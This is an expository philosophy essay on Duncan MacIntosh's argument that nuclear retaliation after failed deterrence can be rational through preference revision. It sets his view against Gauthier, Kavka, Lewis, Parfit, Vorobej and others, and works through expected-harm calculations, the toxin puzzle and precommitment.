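# Duncan MacIntosh on whether nuclear retaliation can be rational

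## The deterrence dilemma and Gauthier's answer

In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, argues that it can be rational to carry out a nuclear threat that has failed to prevent an attack. His reason differs from the one the philosopher David Gauthier gave in 1984. MacIntosh thinks a rational agent who faces this problem first comes to prefer retaliation, and by retaliating simply does what they now most want to do.

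The question grew out of Cold War strategy in the 1950s. According to Frederick Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, strategists began to hold that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal, and so irrational, but that a serious threat of massive retaliation could still be entirely rational if it was likely to be both necessary and sufficient to prevent an attack. Mutual Assured Destruction is the famous version of this policy. It bothered philosophers that anyone who makes such a threat sincerely must intend to do something they themselves regard as senseless if the attack comes. A *deterrence dilemma* is any case in which sincerely intending to retaliate is the best way to prevent an attack, but retaliating after an attack would only add harm.

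### The case

The standard example comes from Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. A superpower, nation N, sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against its rival. N fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff, but a sincere threat will very probably work. N also knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons to hold its fire if the rival struck anyway. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people, set back economic recovery everywhere, and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka's definition also requires that the harms of the attack and of the retaliation both be very large and roughly equal, or else that the retaliation do the lesser harm.

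MacIntosh keeps the set-up but removes the morality. His agent has one relevant preference, which is to minimize harm to everyone, including the enemy's population. The enemy will probably attack unless the agent truly intends all-out retaliation and will later act on that intention. The agent places no value on revenge, or on keeping its word for its own sake, and retaliating would not deter later attacks. Retaliation could therefore only increase the harm the agent wants to minimize.

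On the usual theory, a rational agent *maximizes*, or chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A rational agent who cares only about avoiding harm therefore chooses the option with the lowest expected harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack causes 50 units of harm and retaliation adds another 50. Without a threat, the chance of an attack is 0.8, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 50 = 40. A sincere threat reduces the chance to 0.01. An attack would then bring retaliation, for a total of 100 units, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Before any attack, an agent who wants to minimise expected harm should therefore form the intention to retaliate. But if the attack happens anyway, the first 50 units of harm cannot be undone and retaliation would add 50 more,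 so the same aim now favours not retaliating.

The result does not depend on such lopsided odds. If *p* is the chance of attack without the threat and *q* the chance with it, the threat pays whenever 100*q* is less than 50*p*, that is, whenever *q* is less than half of *p*. In the example any figure under 0.4 would do. The ratio of a half comes from making the two harms equal. If retaliation added 150 units instead of 50, the threat would have to bring the chance of attack below a quarter of what it was, which is one reason why Kavka needs a clause about scale. (Kroon writes the requirement in directly: the calculation must substantially favour having the intention.)

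With these figures, the agent needs a sincere threat only because the enemy can see through a bluff. A bluffer never retaliates and so would lose 50 units if attacked, rather than 100. A bluff that kept the chance of attack under 0.02 would therefore be better than a sincere threat. But the enemy would detect the bluff, so the chance of attack would remain near 0.8.

### Four questions

MacIntosh divides the dilemma into four problems. The intention problem is whether one can rationally acquire an intention when acquiring it maximizes but acting on it does not. The action problem is whether, if one could, one could also rationally act on it. The link problem is whether the intention and the action must be either both rational or both irrational. The determination problem is, if so, whether the rationality of the intention decides that of the action or the reverse. These problems are a good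 way to tell the main positions apart.

Gauthier was writing about rationality, but some of the others were writing about morality, which complicates comparing their answers. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, deals with this by supposing that the agent's ends are morally good, and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them irrationally. Then the moral thing to do is also the rational thing to do, and the answers can be compared.

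Anthony Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend it, even conditionally. A court may intend to imprison someone if the jury convicts, but only because imprisoning a convict is legitimate. Massacring a civilian population is never legitimate, so nobody may intend to do it if attacked. Kenny concedes that deterrence may require only a willingness to use the weapons, not an intention, but he condemns that willingness on the same ground. He also recognizes that a retaliatory strike cannot make deterrence work after it has failed, and he describes a friend who says one must strike anyway as "a man with murder in his heart."

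Kavka thinks that Kenny's principle fails for deterrent intentions. Ordinarily the only important effects of an intention are the acts it leads to, so we can safely judge the intention by the act. But a deterrent intention also affects the enemy, and if it does so as the agent hopes, the act never happens. In such a case it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention just by resolving to, because they see conclusive reasons against retaliating, and a disposition to act against one's own view of the reasons is not a rational intention. They would have to corrupt themselves first, for example through re-education that left them caring more for retribution than for innocent lives.

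Lewis also holds that it is right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it, but he is less troubled by this. He treats forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow as two actions, each to be assessed separately. He finds it sad that the action one should perform might cause the one that one shouldn't. He calls a person who forms the intention and stands ready to retaliate a strange mixture of good and evil, and he sees no need for a single overall judgment.

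Gauthier's answer is that it is right to form the intention and right to act on it. He agrees with Kenny that the intention and the act must be judged alike, but unlike Kenny he judges the act by the intention. Reasoning in this order does not by itself lead to approving of retaliation. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin (1985) also starts from the threat when he discusses morality, and he concludes that nobody may bomb noncombatants because he thinks nobody may threaten them. On rationality, he agrees with Kavka and Lewis. Dworkin adds that a fourth position is possible in the moral debate, on which using the weapons is legitimate but threatening to use them is not, though he knows of no one who holds it.

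### From intention to action

MacIntosh reconstructs Gauthier's reasoning, mainly from the 1984 paper "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality", in four steps that he numbers G1 to G4.

G1 concerns only the intention to retaliate. If forming that intention were irrational, a free and rational agent could never benefit from deterrence, because they could not make a credible threat. But a rational action is one that maximizes, and forming the intention maximizes, so forming it must be rational.

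In G2, Gauthier argues from the rationality of intending to retaliate to the rationality of the act itself. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and intending to retaliate is possible and even rationally required, so retaliation must be rational.

G3 supports the same conclusion by appealing to the enemy's expectations. The intention is worth having only if it would deter, and it would deter only if it would probably lead to retaliation. If the agent remains free, rational and well informed, the intention would lead to retaliation only if retaliation were rational. Since it is rational to have such an intention, retaliation must be rational.

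MacIntosh objects that G2 and G3 look like arguments of the form "it would benefit you if this were true, so it is true". He considers the defence that what counts as rational, unlike what counts as true, might depend on what it is beneficial to count as rational. He replies that even so, if forming the intention is rational only when it can cause retaliation, then retaliation must be something the intention can cause, but it need not be rational. Anyone who accepts the premise of G2 can also argue in the opposite direction that retaliation is irrational because it does not maximize, and so nobody can rationally intend it.

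G4 is meant to block that reversal by denying that an action must maximize in order to be rational. A *straightforward maximizer* picks the maximizing action at every choice. Such an agent will not retaliate after an attack, and the enemy knows it, so the threat is empty. But an agent can also choose to become a different kind of chooser, one who first adopts whichever disposition it maximizes to have and then acts from it. MacIntosh calls this a disposition maximizer. In the illustration above, the straightforward maximizer faces 40 units of expected harm and the disposition maximizer faces 1. So, by their own standard, a straightforward maximizer has reason to stop being one. After that change, on Gauthier's view, they will retaliate if the enemy attacks.

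This argument shows that it is rational to become someone who would retaliate, but it doesn't settle whether retaliating is rational. The agent may merely have found it useful to acquire a tendency to behave irrationally. To show that retaliating is rational too, Gauthier relies on what MacIntosh calls the *inheritance principle*: if it is rational to intend or be disposed to do something, it is rational to do it. The principle applies so long as nothing has changed except that the threat has failed, a possibility the agent took into account from the start. This gives a new test, *dispositional rationality*, under which an action is rational if it expresses a disposition whose adoption maximized expected utility. If someone objects that the agent is following an old policy without asking whether it still makes sense, Gauthier can answer that the policy was a good one and that not asking was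 part of it.

Other readers found much the same argument in Gauthier. Lewis, quoting the version Gauthier read at a conference in Maryland, identifies the vital step as "moving from the rationality of intention to the rationality of action". Dworkin reports that Gauthier assesses carrying out the threat as part of the policy, not as a separate act. Kroon instead emphasizes the agent's integrity over time. The person who retaliates is the same person who rationally formed the intention, and nothing inside them has changed, so it seems odd to call them irrational for following through. Kroon objects that integrity also counts against forming the intention, and asks how someone who otherwise rejects vicious and useless acts can keep their integrity while forming an intention to commit one.

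Gauthier's answer therefore depends on the inheritance principle. Stephen Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, finds the same principle in Gauthier's theory of cooperation. People can often tell whether someone is disposed to keep agreements, so those who are get offers that a pure maximizer never gets, and they end up better off. Gauthier infers that keeping the agreement is rational, even when cheating would bring a greater benefit. He writes that if a fully rational person's dispositions are rational, then "surely her choices are also rational."

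Derek Parfit, whose reply to an argument of this kind Darwall sets out, saw no reason to grant that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Suppose that being rational is a matter of serving some aim. Acquiring a disposition may then serve the aim even when acting on it does not. There is no contradiction in this, because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts. Lewis makes the same point against Gauthier's charge that one cannot consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Gauthier is badly placed to resist it because, as Darwall notes, the considerations that draw him towards maximizing also threaten to undermine his attack on it.

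None of this shows that dispositional rationality forbids retaliation on its own terms. Mark Vorobej tried to show that in 1986, arguing that after an attack, the disposition that maximizes utility is no longer a retaliatory one. MacIntosh builds on his objection. Gauthier himself stopped defending the carrying out of such threats in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Lewis came close to MacIntosh's solution in a footnote, where he asked whether implanting an intention means implanting a desire to fulfil it.

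### Whether the dilemma is real

Lewis applauded the part of Gauthier's paper that separates the cases of deterrence that pose the dilemma from those that do not. No dilemma arises if forming the intention is a bad idea for some independent reason, such as being too risky, unlikely to work, or damaging to relations between the parties. There is also no dilemma if the agent has a better method available, such as pretending, making retaliation automatic, letting the enemy fear an uncontrolled rage, or leaving everyone guessing. Finally, no dilemma arises if retaliation would serve a real purpose, or would at least seem to have a chance of serving one when the time came. A country can arrange this in advance by staking its reputation on its threat.

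Gauthier and Kavka had both declined to say that American nuclear deterrence was a dilemma. Lewis thought that they should have gone further and denied it, because people would mistake a much-discussed puzzle for reality. He denies it because the president would know too little after a large attack. He would know that there had been many explosions, and roughly where some of them were, but not which way the winds were blowing, whether plague and economic collapse would kill more people than the blasts, or whether he still had a country to protect. A counterattack might be useless, or it might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet fired or stop the war before all was lost. The president could not know that only vengeance was left, so nobody needs to intend useless vengeance beforehand. It is enough to intend whatever counterattack would be right, which Lewis thinks is frightening enough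 to deter. If officials do intend something worse, they are wrong to, because the extra menace is dangerous and isn't needed to deter.

That last step rests on a factual premise, as Lewis says, and his main evidence is that a much smaller arsenal seemed to be enough to deter Stalin. Kavka, in discussion, and Kenny, in a 1965 essay, had suggested that behind the measured threat there must be a more severe one, to answer an all-out attack on cities in kind. Lewis replied that no one under such an attack could recognize it as all-out. Kroon was not persuaded. He believes that real governments did hold to the policy of massive retaliation, though perhaps inconsistently or only as a last resort.

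Kavka had been cautious about this from the beginning. He wrote in 1978 that few actual situations will meet his conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising option. The balance of terror may be one that does, if the strategists are right that only a real intention to retaliate deters. He thought the paradoxes mattered even if no government had ever been in nation N's position, since they would show that some familiar moral principles can be relied on only if nobody is ever in that position.

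## MacIntosh's case against Gauthier: dispositions and precommitment

Lewis and Parfit resisted Gauthier by denying that an act inherits its rationality from the intention behind it. Mark Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, grants him that principle and argues that retaliation is irrational anyway. As MacIntosh presents it, the argument runs:

1. An action is rational if it expresses the disposition that it maximizes to have.
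2. After an attack, it maximizes to have a disposition not to retaliate.
3. So retaliating after an attack is irrational.
4. If it is rational to intend something, it is rational to do it.
5. So it is irrational to intend to retaliate.

The first premise is dispositional rationality and the fourth is the inheritance principle, so Gauthier accepts both. The second follows from the structure of the dilemma, since after an attack a retaliatory disposition can only add harm. MacIntosh (1992) points out in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* that if Vorobej is right, agents who want to minimize harm cannot deter anyone by rationally threatening a rational retaliation.

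Gauthier faces the *reversion problem*. Once a useful disposition has had its effect on others, the agent should drop it by the same standard that justified adopting it. MacIntosh had already raised this problem against Gauthier's theory of cooperation, and later raised it against the theory Gauthier published in 1994.

Gauthier had already given an answer in 1984, which Davion (1995) quotes at length in *Souci et connexion dans l'éthique de la politique générale*. The agent took the harm of retaliating into account, weighted by its probability, when deciding whether to form the intention, so they should not count it again after an attack, when deciding whether to carry the intention out. In the earlier illustration, the possible retaliation accounts for half of the 1 unit of expected harm under a sincere threat (0.01 × 50 = 0.5).

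MacIntosh replies that the attack has changed the situation. Before it, adopting the disposition could lead to either deterrence or retaliation. Now deterrence is impossible, and retaliation is certain unless the agent changes attitude. The agent earlier accepted half a unit of expected harm in return for a much lower chance of attack, but now has to accept 50 units for no benefit.

Gauthier also describes the issue as a choice between judging actions one at a time and judging long stretches of conduct as a whole. Davion thinks this misdescribes the disagreement, because one can judge whole policies and still judge them again when they fail. Under the reconsideration principle she proposes, consequences justify a policy at a given time only if the policy makes some gain likely then or later. Gauthier would reject the principle, since his deterrer, once deterrence has failed, retaliates without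 expecting any gain. Davion argues that without the principle, a policy's justification is no longer connected to its success.

Gauthier can still say that being the kind of person who stands by old dispositions maximizes utility, because nobody fears a threat from someone who will recalculate before carrying it out. MacIntosh answers that the same problem arises for the choice of what kind of person to be, since after an attack, being someone who recalculates maximizes utility.

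The best defence of Gauthier on this point is Dean's *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization* (1997), which MacIntosh refereed. Dean accepts that a change in the world can make a good policy a bad one. But if a policy is the best one for a certain situation, he finds it perverse to say that it becomes wrong merely because that situation arises. That seems right about a policy chosen as the best response to the situation. But a retaliatory policy was valuable because it made an attack less likely, not because it was the best response to one, so it no longer helps once an attack has happened.

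### Five accounts of intention

MacIntosh nevertheless worried that Vorobej's argument was too quick, because forming an intention might make the later act rational. Whether it does depends on what an intention is, so he tried five accounts of intention on Gauthier's behalf.

Intending an act may consist of wanting to do something of a certain kind and believing that the act will be of that kind. The agent in the dilemma wants to avoid pointless harm and believes that retaliating would cause it. This desire and belief count against retaliating, so on this view the agent cannot rationally intend to do it.

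An intention might instead be a promise to oneself. A promise can give a reason to someone who cares about keeping promises, but Gauthier stipulates that this agent cares only about minimizing harm. The promise would not deter, and an agent who saw that it was pointless could not sincerely make it. Even if the agent did care about promises, that might not help much. Levy (2009) argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that a promise made to oneself purely for one's own advantage creates only a practical obligation to pursue that advantage. Once the benefit has arrived, breaking the promise serves that advantage better.

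On the third account, to intend something is to have a conclusive reason to do it. The agent adopts a view of rationality on which having rationally intended to retaliate is a conclusive reason to retaliate. But after the attack, keeping that view can only cause more harm, so the agent has conclusive reason to give it up. MacIntosh adds that the benefits of the view are at best a reason to get oneself to believe that the old intention is a good reason, and the belief may still be false. Gauthier conceded something very similar when he imagined a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie, but the reward wouldn't make that belief true.

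MacIntosh also finds it odd to treat intentions as reasons. Either people acquire an intention when they believe they have conclusive reasons, or an intention consists of beliefs and desires. On either view, the intention adds no further reason.

Gauthier himself suggested the fourth account, on which to intend something is to stop reflecting on it, so that when the time comes the agent acts without reopening the question. But after an attack the agent has every reason to reopen it, since reflecting would prevent the retaliation. If they have deadened themselves so thoroughly that they no longer notice this, they are acting in what MacIntosh calls "a non-rational daze". Even if it was rational to enter that state, they would not be freely and rationally choosing to retaliate, which is what Gauthier needs.

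### Precommitment and the toxin puzzle

The remaining account treats a disposition as a mechanism that fixes later behaviour. Gauthier uses "intention", "disposition", "plan" and "policy" almost interchangeably. MacIntosh suggests separating them, so that a disposition is something like a reflex, a habit or a dead man's switch, which the agent cannot revoke and which operates regardless of what they want at the time. Adopting such a disposition is *precommitment*, or fixing one's later behaviour in advance.

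The obvious model is a doomsday machine that launches the missiles automatically after an attack. Objecting to building it because nobody wants it to go off confuses the value of its going off with the expected value of having it. In the illustration, expected harm is 1 unit with the machine and 40 without it. The same reasoning applies to a machine in one's own head. Kavka had pointed out that defenders can hand retaliation over to people known to be eager to punish, to a programmed device, or to their own future selves, if they can first change those selves enough.

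Kavka's 1983 puzzle shows why this differs from intending to retaliate. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of pain and no lasting harm. In Levy's version, a brain scanner checks the intention, and the billionaire pays in the morning, whether or not you then drink the toxin.

By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking can't affect which. You will then have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. You can see all this tonight, and Kavka holds that you cannot intend to do something you believe you will have no good reason to do. So you cannot form the intention or win the money. The retaliator is in the same position, with deterrence in place of the million and the harm of retaliation in place of the toxin.

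MacIntosh changes the offer. Suppose that you get the million for drinking the toxin right now. Then there is no difficulty in intending to drink it, because the balance of reasons favours drinking. Likewise, if you can reduce the expected harm by pressing a button that arms a doomsday machine, you can intend to press the button and then press it. (The two cases are not quite parallel, since drinking now makes the pain certain, whereas the armed machine will probably never fire.)

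Arranging for retaliation and retaliating are therefore different actions that require different intentions. MacIntosh argues that if they were the same, an agent who could do one could do the other. Whether it is rational to intend to retaliate depends on the expected utility of retaliating, but the case for arranging retaliation depends on the expected utility of the arrangement, which includes the harm of retaliation, discounted by its probability, and the benefit of making an attack less likely.

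So precommitment can deter, and a rational agent can choose it, but it avoids the deterrence dilemma more than it solves it. Lewis had already treated automatic retaliation as outside the paradox, and Vorobej says in a note that neither he nor Gauthier is discussing cases in which some external factor determines the response before the attack.

The game theorists Brams and Kilgour, in *Optimal Deterrence*, doubt that Gauthier can leave such cases out. He had claimed that deterrence does not need precommitment. They reply that his calculation is sensible only if precommitments ensure that the retaliator will carry out the threat. They make this point in a note without arguing for it, but the reversion problem provides an argument. An agent without a precommitment mechanism is free to reconsider and will drop the disposition after an attack, and an enemy who foresees this has no reason to fear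 the threat. If Brams and Kilgour are right, Gauthier has to rely on the mechanism and then show that what it makes the agent do is a rational action.

### Whether anyone chooses to retaliate

Gauthier thinks of retaliation as a choice the agent makes freely and rationally after the attack. On the ordinary view, an action is behaviour that comes from what the agent wants at the time or just beforehand. By that standard, an agent whose inner mechanism launches the missiles against their wishes is not acting, just as a country is not acting when its doomsday machine fires.

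MacIntosh constructs a counter-argument. Before any attack, the agent wanted a mechanism that would retaliate if the agent were attacked. A mechanism that failed to retaliate would not satisfy that preference, so if there is an attack, the retaliation is among the events that satisfy it. Actions are the same when the same preferences cause and justify them, and preferences are the same when the same events would satisfy them. Retaliation is therefore part of one extended action that began when the agent adopted the mechanism. If there is no attack, the action ends with the adoption. Since the agent adopted the mechanism rationally and voluntarily, the retaliation is also part of something rational and voluntary.

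This makes the agent responsible for what the machine does. It also places the choice before the attack, which doesn't help Gauthier. MacIntosh compares the agent to a poisoner who puts a slow-acting poison in someone's soup. After the victim drinks it, the poisoner has a change of heart, but there is no antidote and the victim dies. The poisoner killed the victim freely, voluntarily and rationally, but did not choose to kill anyone after the victim drank the poison.

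Gauthier could reply that a new theory of rationality needs a new theory of action. If a rational choice is one that expresses a maximizing disposition, then perhaps an action is behaviour that comes from the agent's disposition at the time, whatever they would prefer. The retaliation would then count as an action chosen after the attack. MacIntosh is willing to consider this redefinition, but he argues that retaliation fails even by that standard.

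### Three times

Let t1 be a time before the attack, t2 the moment just after it, when the agent is deciding what to do, and t3 the moment when the agent will retaliate, if at all. MacIntosh applies Gauthier's principle of dispositional rationality first at t1 and then at t2.

At t1, adopting a disposition to retaliate at t3 maximizes utility, so the principle implies that retaliating at t3 is rational. By t2, the attack has happened, and retaliating would add 50 units of harm for no benefit. Adopting a disposition to refrain at t3 now maximizes utility, so the same principle implies that refraining is rational. The agent should arrange at t1 to be unable to refrain at t3, and at t2 to refrain. Because the agent can't do both, MacIntosh concludes that the principle is incoherent as a general account of rationality.

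MacIntosh thinks an irrevocable mechanism gives the agent an excuse for retaliating but does not make retaliating rational, even if it leaves nothing to decide at t2. In his view, whether retaliating is rational depends on whether it would be rational to revoke the disposition if one could, and by Gauthier's own test it would be. Parfit similarly argues that the strength of a disastrous disposition may protect a person who cannot overcome it from some kinds of criticism, but cannot show that acting on it is rational.

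The real force of MacIntosh's argument is that dispositional rationality, combined with the inheritance principle, makes the same act both rational and irrational. Retaliating at t3 is rational because of the disposition adopted at t1, and irrational because of the one it would maximize to adopt at t2. Conflicting advice at different times is not a fault in itself. A straightforward maximizer should also build the doomsday machine at t1 and disconnect it at t2 if possible. But those are two different acts, and the straightforward maximizer always judges that retaliating at t3 would only add harm.

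Gauthier could reply by giving priority to t1 and saying that a rational agent acts on the disposition it was maximizing to adopt when the final choice was still in the future. MacIntosh answers that the final choice is still in the future at t2. He finds no principled reason to prefer the earlier disposition, and the later one is closer to the act and maximizes at the time of acting.

Gauthier might also object that this begs the question, because it judges the retaliatory disposition by what the agent wants after the attack, whereas he thinks a rational agent judges everything by the disposition already adopted. But he would then have to explain why that disposition should be the standard. The only available reason is that it is rational to have, which for Gauthier means that having it maximizes, and after the attack it no longer does.

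The remaining defence returns to G3, the argument from the enemy's expectations. On this argument, a rational agent can deter only if some disposition makes retaliation rational, so some disposition must make it rational. MacIntosh again replies that this shows only that it would be useful if some disposition did. He expects Gauthier to find these replies maddening, since the point of adopting the disposition was to secure the later behaviour. In his 1992 paper he says that Vorobej's criticism "can be made conclusive", and cites this argument among others.

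### Parfit and Levy on the inheritance principle

Vorobej and MacIntosh argue that even if acts inherit rationality from dispositions, retaliation has no suitable disposition to inherit it from. Parfit and Levy argue against the claim that acts inherit rationality in this way. If Parfit and Levy are right, Gauthier's argument would fail even if he could justify giving priority to the time before the attack.

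Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide their intentions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who plans to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other's only defence is to become a threat-ignorer. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the second to refuse and die, because it was reasonable to expect the disposition to be beneficial. Gauthier at first accepted this, but later said that one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better.

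So Parfit supposes instead that the disposition saved the threat-ignorer's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view still implies that the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. The equivalent in deterrence would be a country whose threat prevented one attack but not the next. Parfit thinks it would plainly be rational to lose the disposition at this point, and that Gauthier therefore can't insist that it is rational to act on it.

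Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is making one's life go better. That gets the coconut case right, but it also makes retaliation irrational after deterrence has failed. Parfit adds that Gauthier would have to give up much of his theory of morality, since it would be rational to break any promise that one could break secretly and profitably.

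Another of Parfit's cases comes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the father opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts were rational because they helped to convince the robber. Parfit supposes instead that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts achieve nothing. They still come from an advantageous disposition, so on Gauthier's view they are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

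The case also undermines Gauthier's claim that one cannot accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. The man's policy requires only that he be insane, and what he does while insane is an unwelcome side effect. Deterrence similarly requires a disposition to retaliate, and retaliating contributes nothing to its success. Gauthier tried to weaken the appeal to intuition by saying that "rationality" was a technical term in their debate. Parfit replied that Gauthier was trying to correct our ordinary ideas about rationality, and could not do that by giving the word a new meaning.

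Levy addresses a later argument by Gauthier about whole courses of action. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it brings $1 million and a day of pain, which is better than doing neither. Intending to drink and then backing out would be better still, but Gauthier says nobody can coherently plan that, because someone who plans to back out does not intend to drink. He concludes that drinking is rational because it is part of the best available course.

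Levy grants that the course is rational but denies that this makes each part of it rational. Gauthier judges the course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. By the same method, one should compare drinking with not drinking, and drinking has the worse outcome. Gauthier could reject the presumption that acts and courses should be judged alike, but Levy holds that he would need an argument other than the usefulness of believing otherwise.

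Lewis, Parfit and Levy accept that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. MacIntosh wants to keep Gauthier's conclusion that the act is rational too, and he infers that a rational commitment to retaliate must be a change in the agent's preferences.

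## MacIntosh's solution: changing what one prefers

Gauthier's agent prefers throughout to minimize harm, but acts against that preference after an attack. MacIntosh instead proposes *preference revision*, the view that agents should replace their preferences when having different ones would best serve the preferences they have now.

MacIntosh (1993) gives an example in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*. You have no marbles and want as many as possible. Someone with plenty, who is tired of guarding them, offers you five if you come to want exactly five, because you would then stop trying to steal more. If you go on wanting as many as possible, you get none. So your desire for as many marbles as possible gives you a reason to give up that desire.

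In the deterrence dilemma, the reasoning runs:

1. Before any attack, the agent wants harm to everyone to be as small as possible.
2. The enemy will probably attack unless it expects retaliation. A rational agent retaliates only if retaliating maximizes on the preferences they have at that moment, so they can deter only by preferring retaliation.
3. Preferring retaliation would therefore best serve the desire for minimal harm, so the agent comes to prefer it. They now want minimal harm except after an attack, when they want retaliation more.
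4. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating is what the agent most wants, and so it maximizes.

The agent always maximizes on the preferences they have at the time. MacIntosh therefore keeps the usual rule of rational choice and gives up only the assumption that rationality takes preferences as given. He thinks it is irrational to keep one's preferences if having different ones would better achieve what one now wants. The inheritance principle also holds, because the preference that makes it rational to intend retaliation also makes it rational to retaliate.

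The new preference must be *intrinsic*, so the agent must want retaliation for its own sake. An *instrumental* preference, for what retaliation would bring about, would lapse once deterrence had failed. MacIntosh lists three familiar reasons for preferring something: it is objectively good, it has a property one already likes, or it would cause something one wants. He adds a fourth, that the preference itself would cause something one wants. The agent can therefore have an instrumental reason to acquire an intrinsic preference.

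This also lets him avoid the reversion problem. His agent, unlike Gauthier's, no longer wants minimal harm after an attack, so they would have a reason to change back only if doing so made retaliation more likely. MacIntosh imagines a paternalist who won't let the agent retaliate, but will retaliate on their behalf if they become a pacifist. An agent who wanted retaliation should then become a pacifist, but without such an offer they should retaliate.

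### The 1992 calculation

The desire for minimal harm seems to count against preferring retaliation as well as for it, since retaliation does harm. In 1992 MacIntosh compared the two sides numerically. Retaliating would certainly cause 50 units of harm and refraining would cause none, so he values refraining at 50. If the agent acquires the retaliatory preference, there is a 0.99 chance of saving 100 units of harm, because there is neither an attack nor retaliation, and a 0.01 chance of suffering all 100:

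0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98

His manuscript gives 97.9, but the slip makes no difference, since both figures are well above 50.

The comparison looks unfair because the 50 is the value of a choice made after an attack, while the 98 is the value of a change made beforehand, when an attack will probably never come. MacIntosh defends it by assuming that the agent cannot retaliate without preferring to, and cannot prefer to retaliate and then fail to do so if attacked. Acquiring the preference therefore rules out refraining, and the agent should choose whichever is worth more. He adds that the agent's ordinary aversion to retaliating has no independent weight because it comes entirely from their aversion to harm, which the retaliatory preference serves better.

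The defence works if both figures describe policies chosen before the attack. In the 1992 version of the dilemma, the enemy will attack anyone who would not retaliate, so out of a possible 100 units of harm, a policy of refraining saves 50, and the retaliatory preference saves 0.99 × 100 = 99 on average. (The figure of 98 comes from counting the worst outcome as a loss of 100 instead of as nothing saved.) With the 0.8 chance of attack used earlier, refraining would save 60 on average, still far less than 99.

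After an attack, however, retaliating saves nothing and refraining saves 50. So the calculation supports acquiring the preference, but doesn't show that retaliating is rational by the agent's original standard. Lewis and Kavka could accept every number in it. If anything makes retaliation rational, it is the change in the agent's standard.

### Whether the new preference fits the others

Lewis considered this possibility in a footnote to *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. An intention seems to be a compound of beliefs and desires about your future actions, so implanting an intention would require implanting a desire to fulfil it. Fulfilling the intention would then be instrumentally rational. Lewis replied that if the new desire doesn't cohere with your others, fulfilling the intention is rational only in a minimal sense, because it doesn't serve your desires as a whole.

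MacIntosh accepts Lewis's reply for an isolated desire to retaliate, which would conflict with the agent's stronger preferences. But MacIntosh's agent changes the whole ranking of preferences, so that retaliation comes above everything else after an attack and no stronger preference conflicts with it. Lewis's reply doesn't rule this out, because it concerned only desires that fail to cohere with the agent's other desires.

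But the agent should also change their preferences as little as possible. People tend to bring about what they prefer, so keeping a preference usually helps to satisfy it. In MacIntosh's version the agent still hates harm, except in retaliation against a certain kind of attacker. That revives Lewis's worry, because the harm of retaliation is just like the harm the agent still hates. MacIntosh answers that the agent's attitudes have different objects. They now want a package that includes the earlier threat as well as the harm. They used not to care about that difference but now do, and they would treat any similar case the same way.

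This makes the ranking consistent, which is all that decision theory requires. But consistency is a weak standard, since someone who hated all suffering except suffering in towns whose names have an odd number of letters would also meet it. Lewis may have meant something stronger by desires that "cohere rationally".

### Attackers whom no threat could deter

Suppose the agent acquires the preference, the enemy attacks, and the agent then learns that nothing could have deterred this enemy. Retaliation now seems doubly pointless, since even the threat had no chance of working. MacIntosh therefore says the agent should want to retaliate only against attackers whom the agent's readiness to retaliate would have deterred. He uses "deter" to mean lowering the chance of an attack, so a threat may have deterred an enemy who attacked anyway.

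An attack is still evidence that the attacker could not have been deterred. Suppose one enemy in 100 will attack no matter what, and each of the other 99 has a 0.01 chance of attacking someone who would retaliate. The first enemy will certainly attack, and the other 99 will produce 0.99 attacks on average. After an attack, the agent should therefore think it about as likely as not that no threat would have worked. An agent who retaliates only when confident that the attacker was deterrable would then not retaliate, and an enemy who foresaw this would have less to fear. So the restriction avoids some pointless retaliation but may weaken the threat.

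### Self-corruption

Kavka thought that a good and rational agent would have to corrupt themselves to become a retaliator. MacIntosh distinguishes three things this might mean. First, the agent might acquire a tendency to act against their own preferences. Second, they might add a retaliatory preference that conflicts with the rest and then act on it. MacIntosh agrees that both would be corruptions of reason. Third, the agent might revise their beliefs or preferences so thoroughly that retaliating maximizes their expected utility. He agrees that changing one's beliefs because it is useful would also be a corruption, but not changing one's preferences. Kavka condemns the new preferences only by the standard of the old ones, and by that standard the agent was right to replace them.

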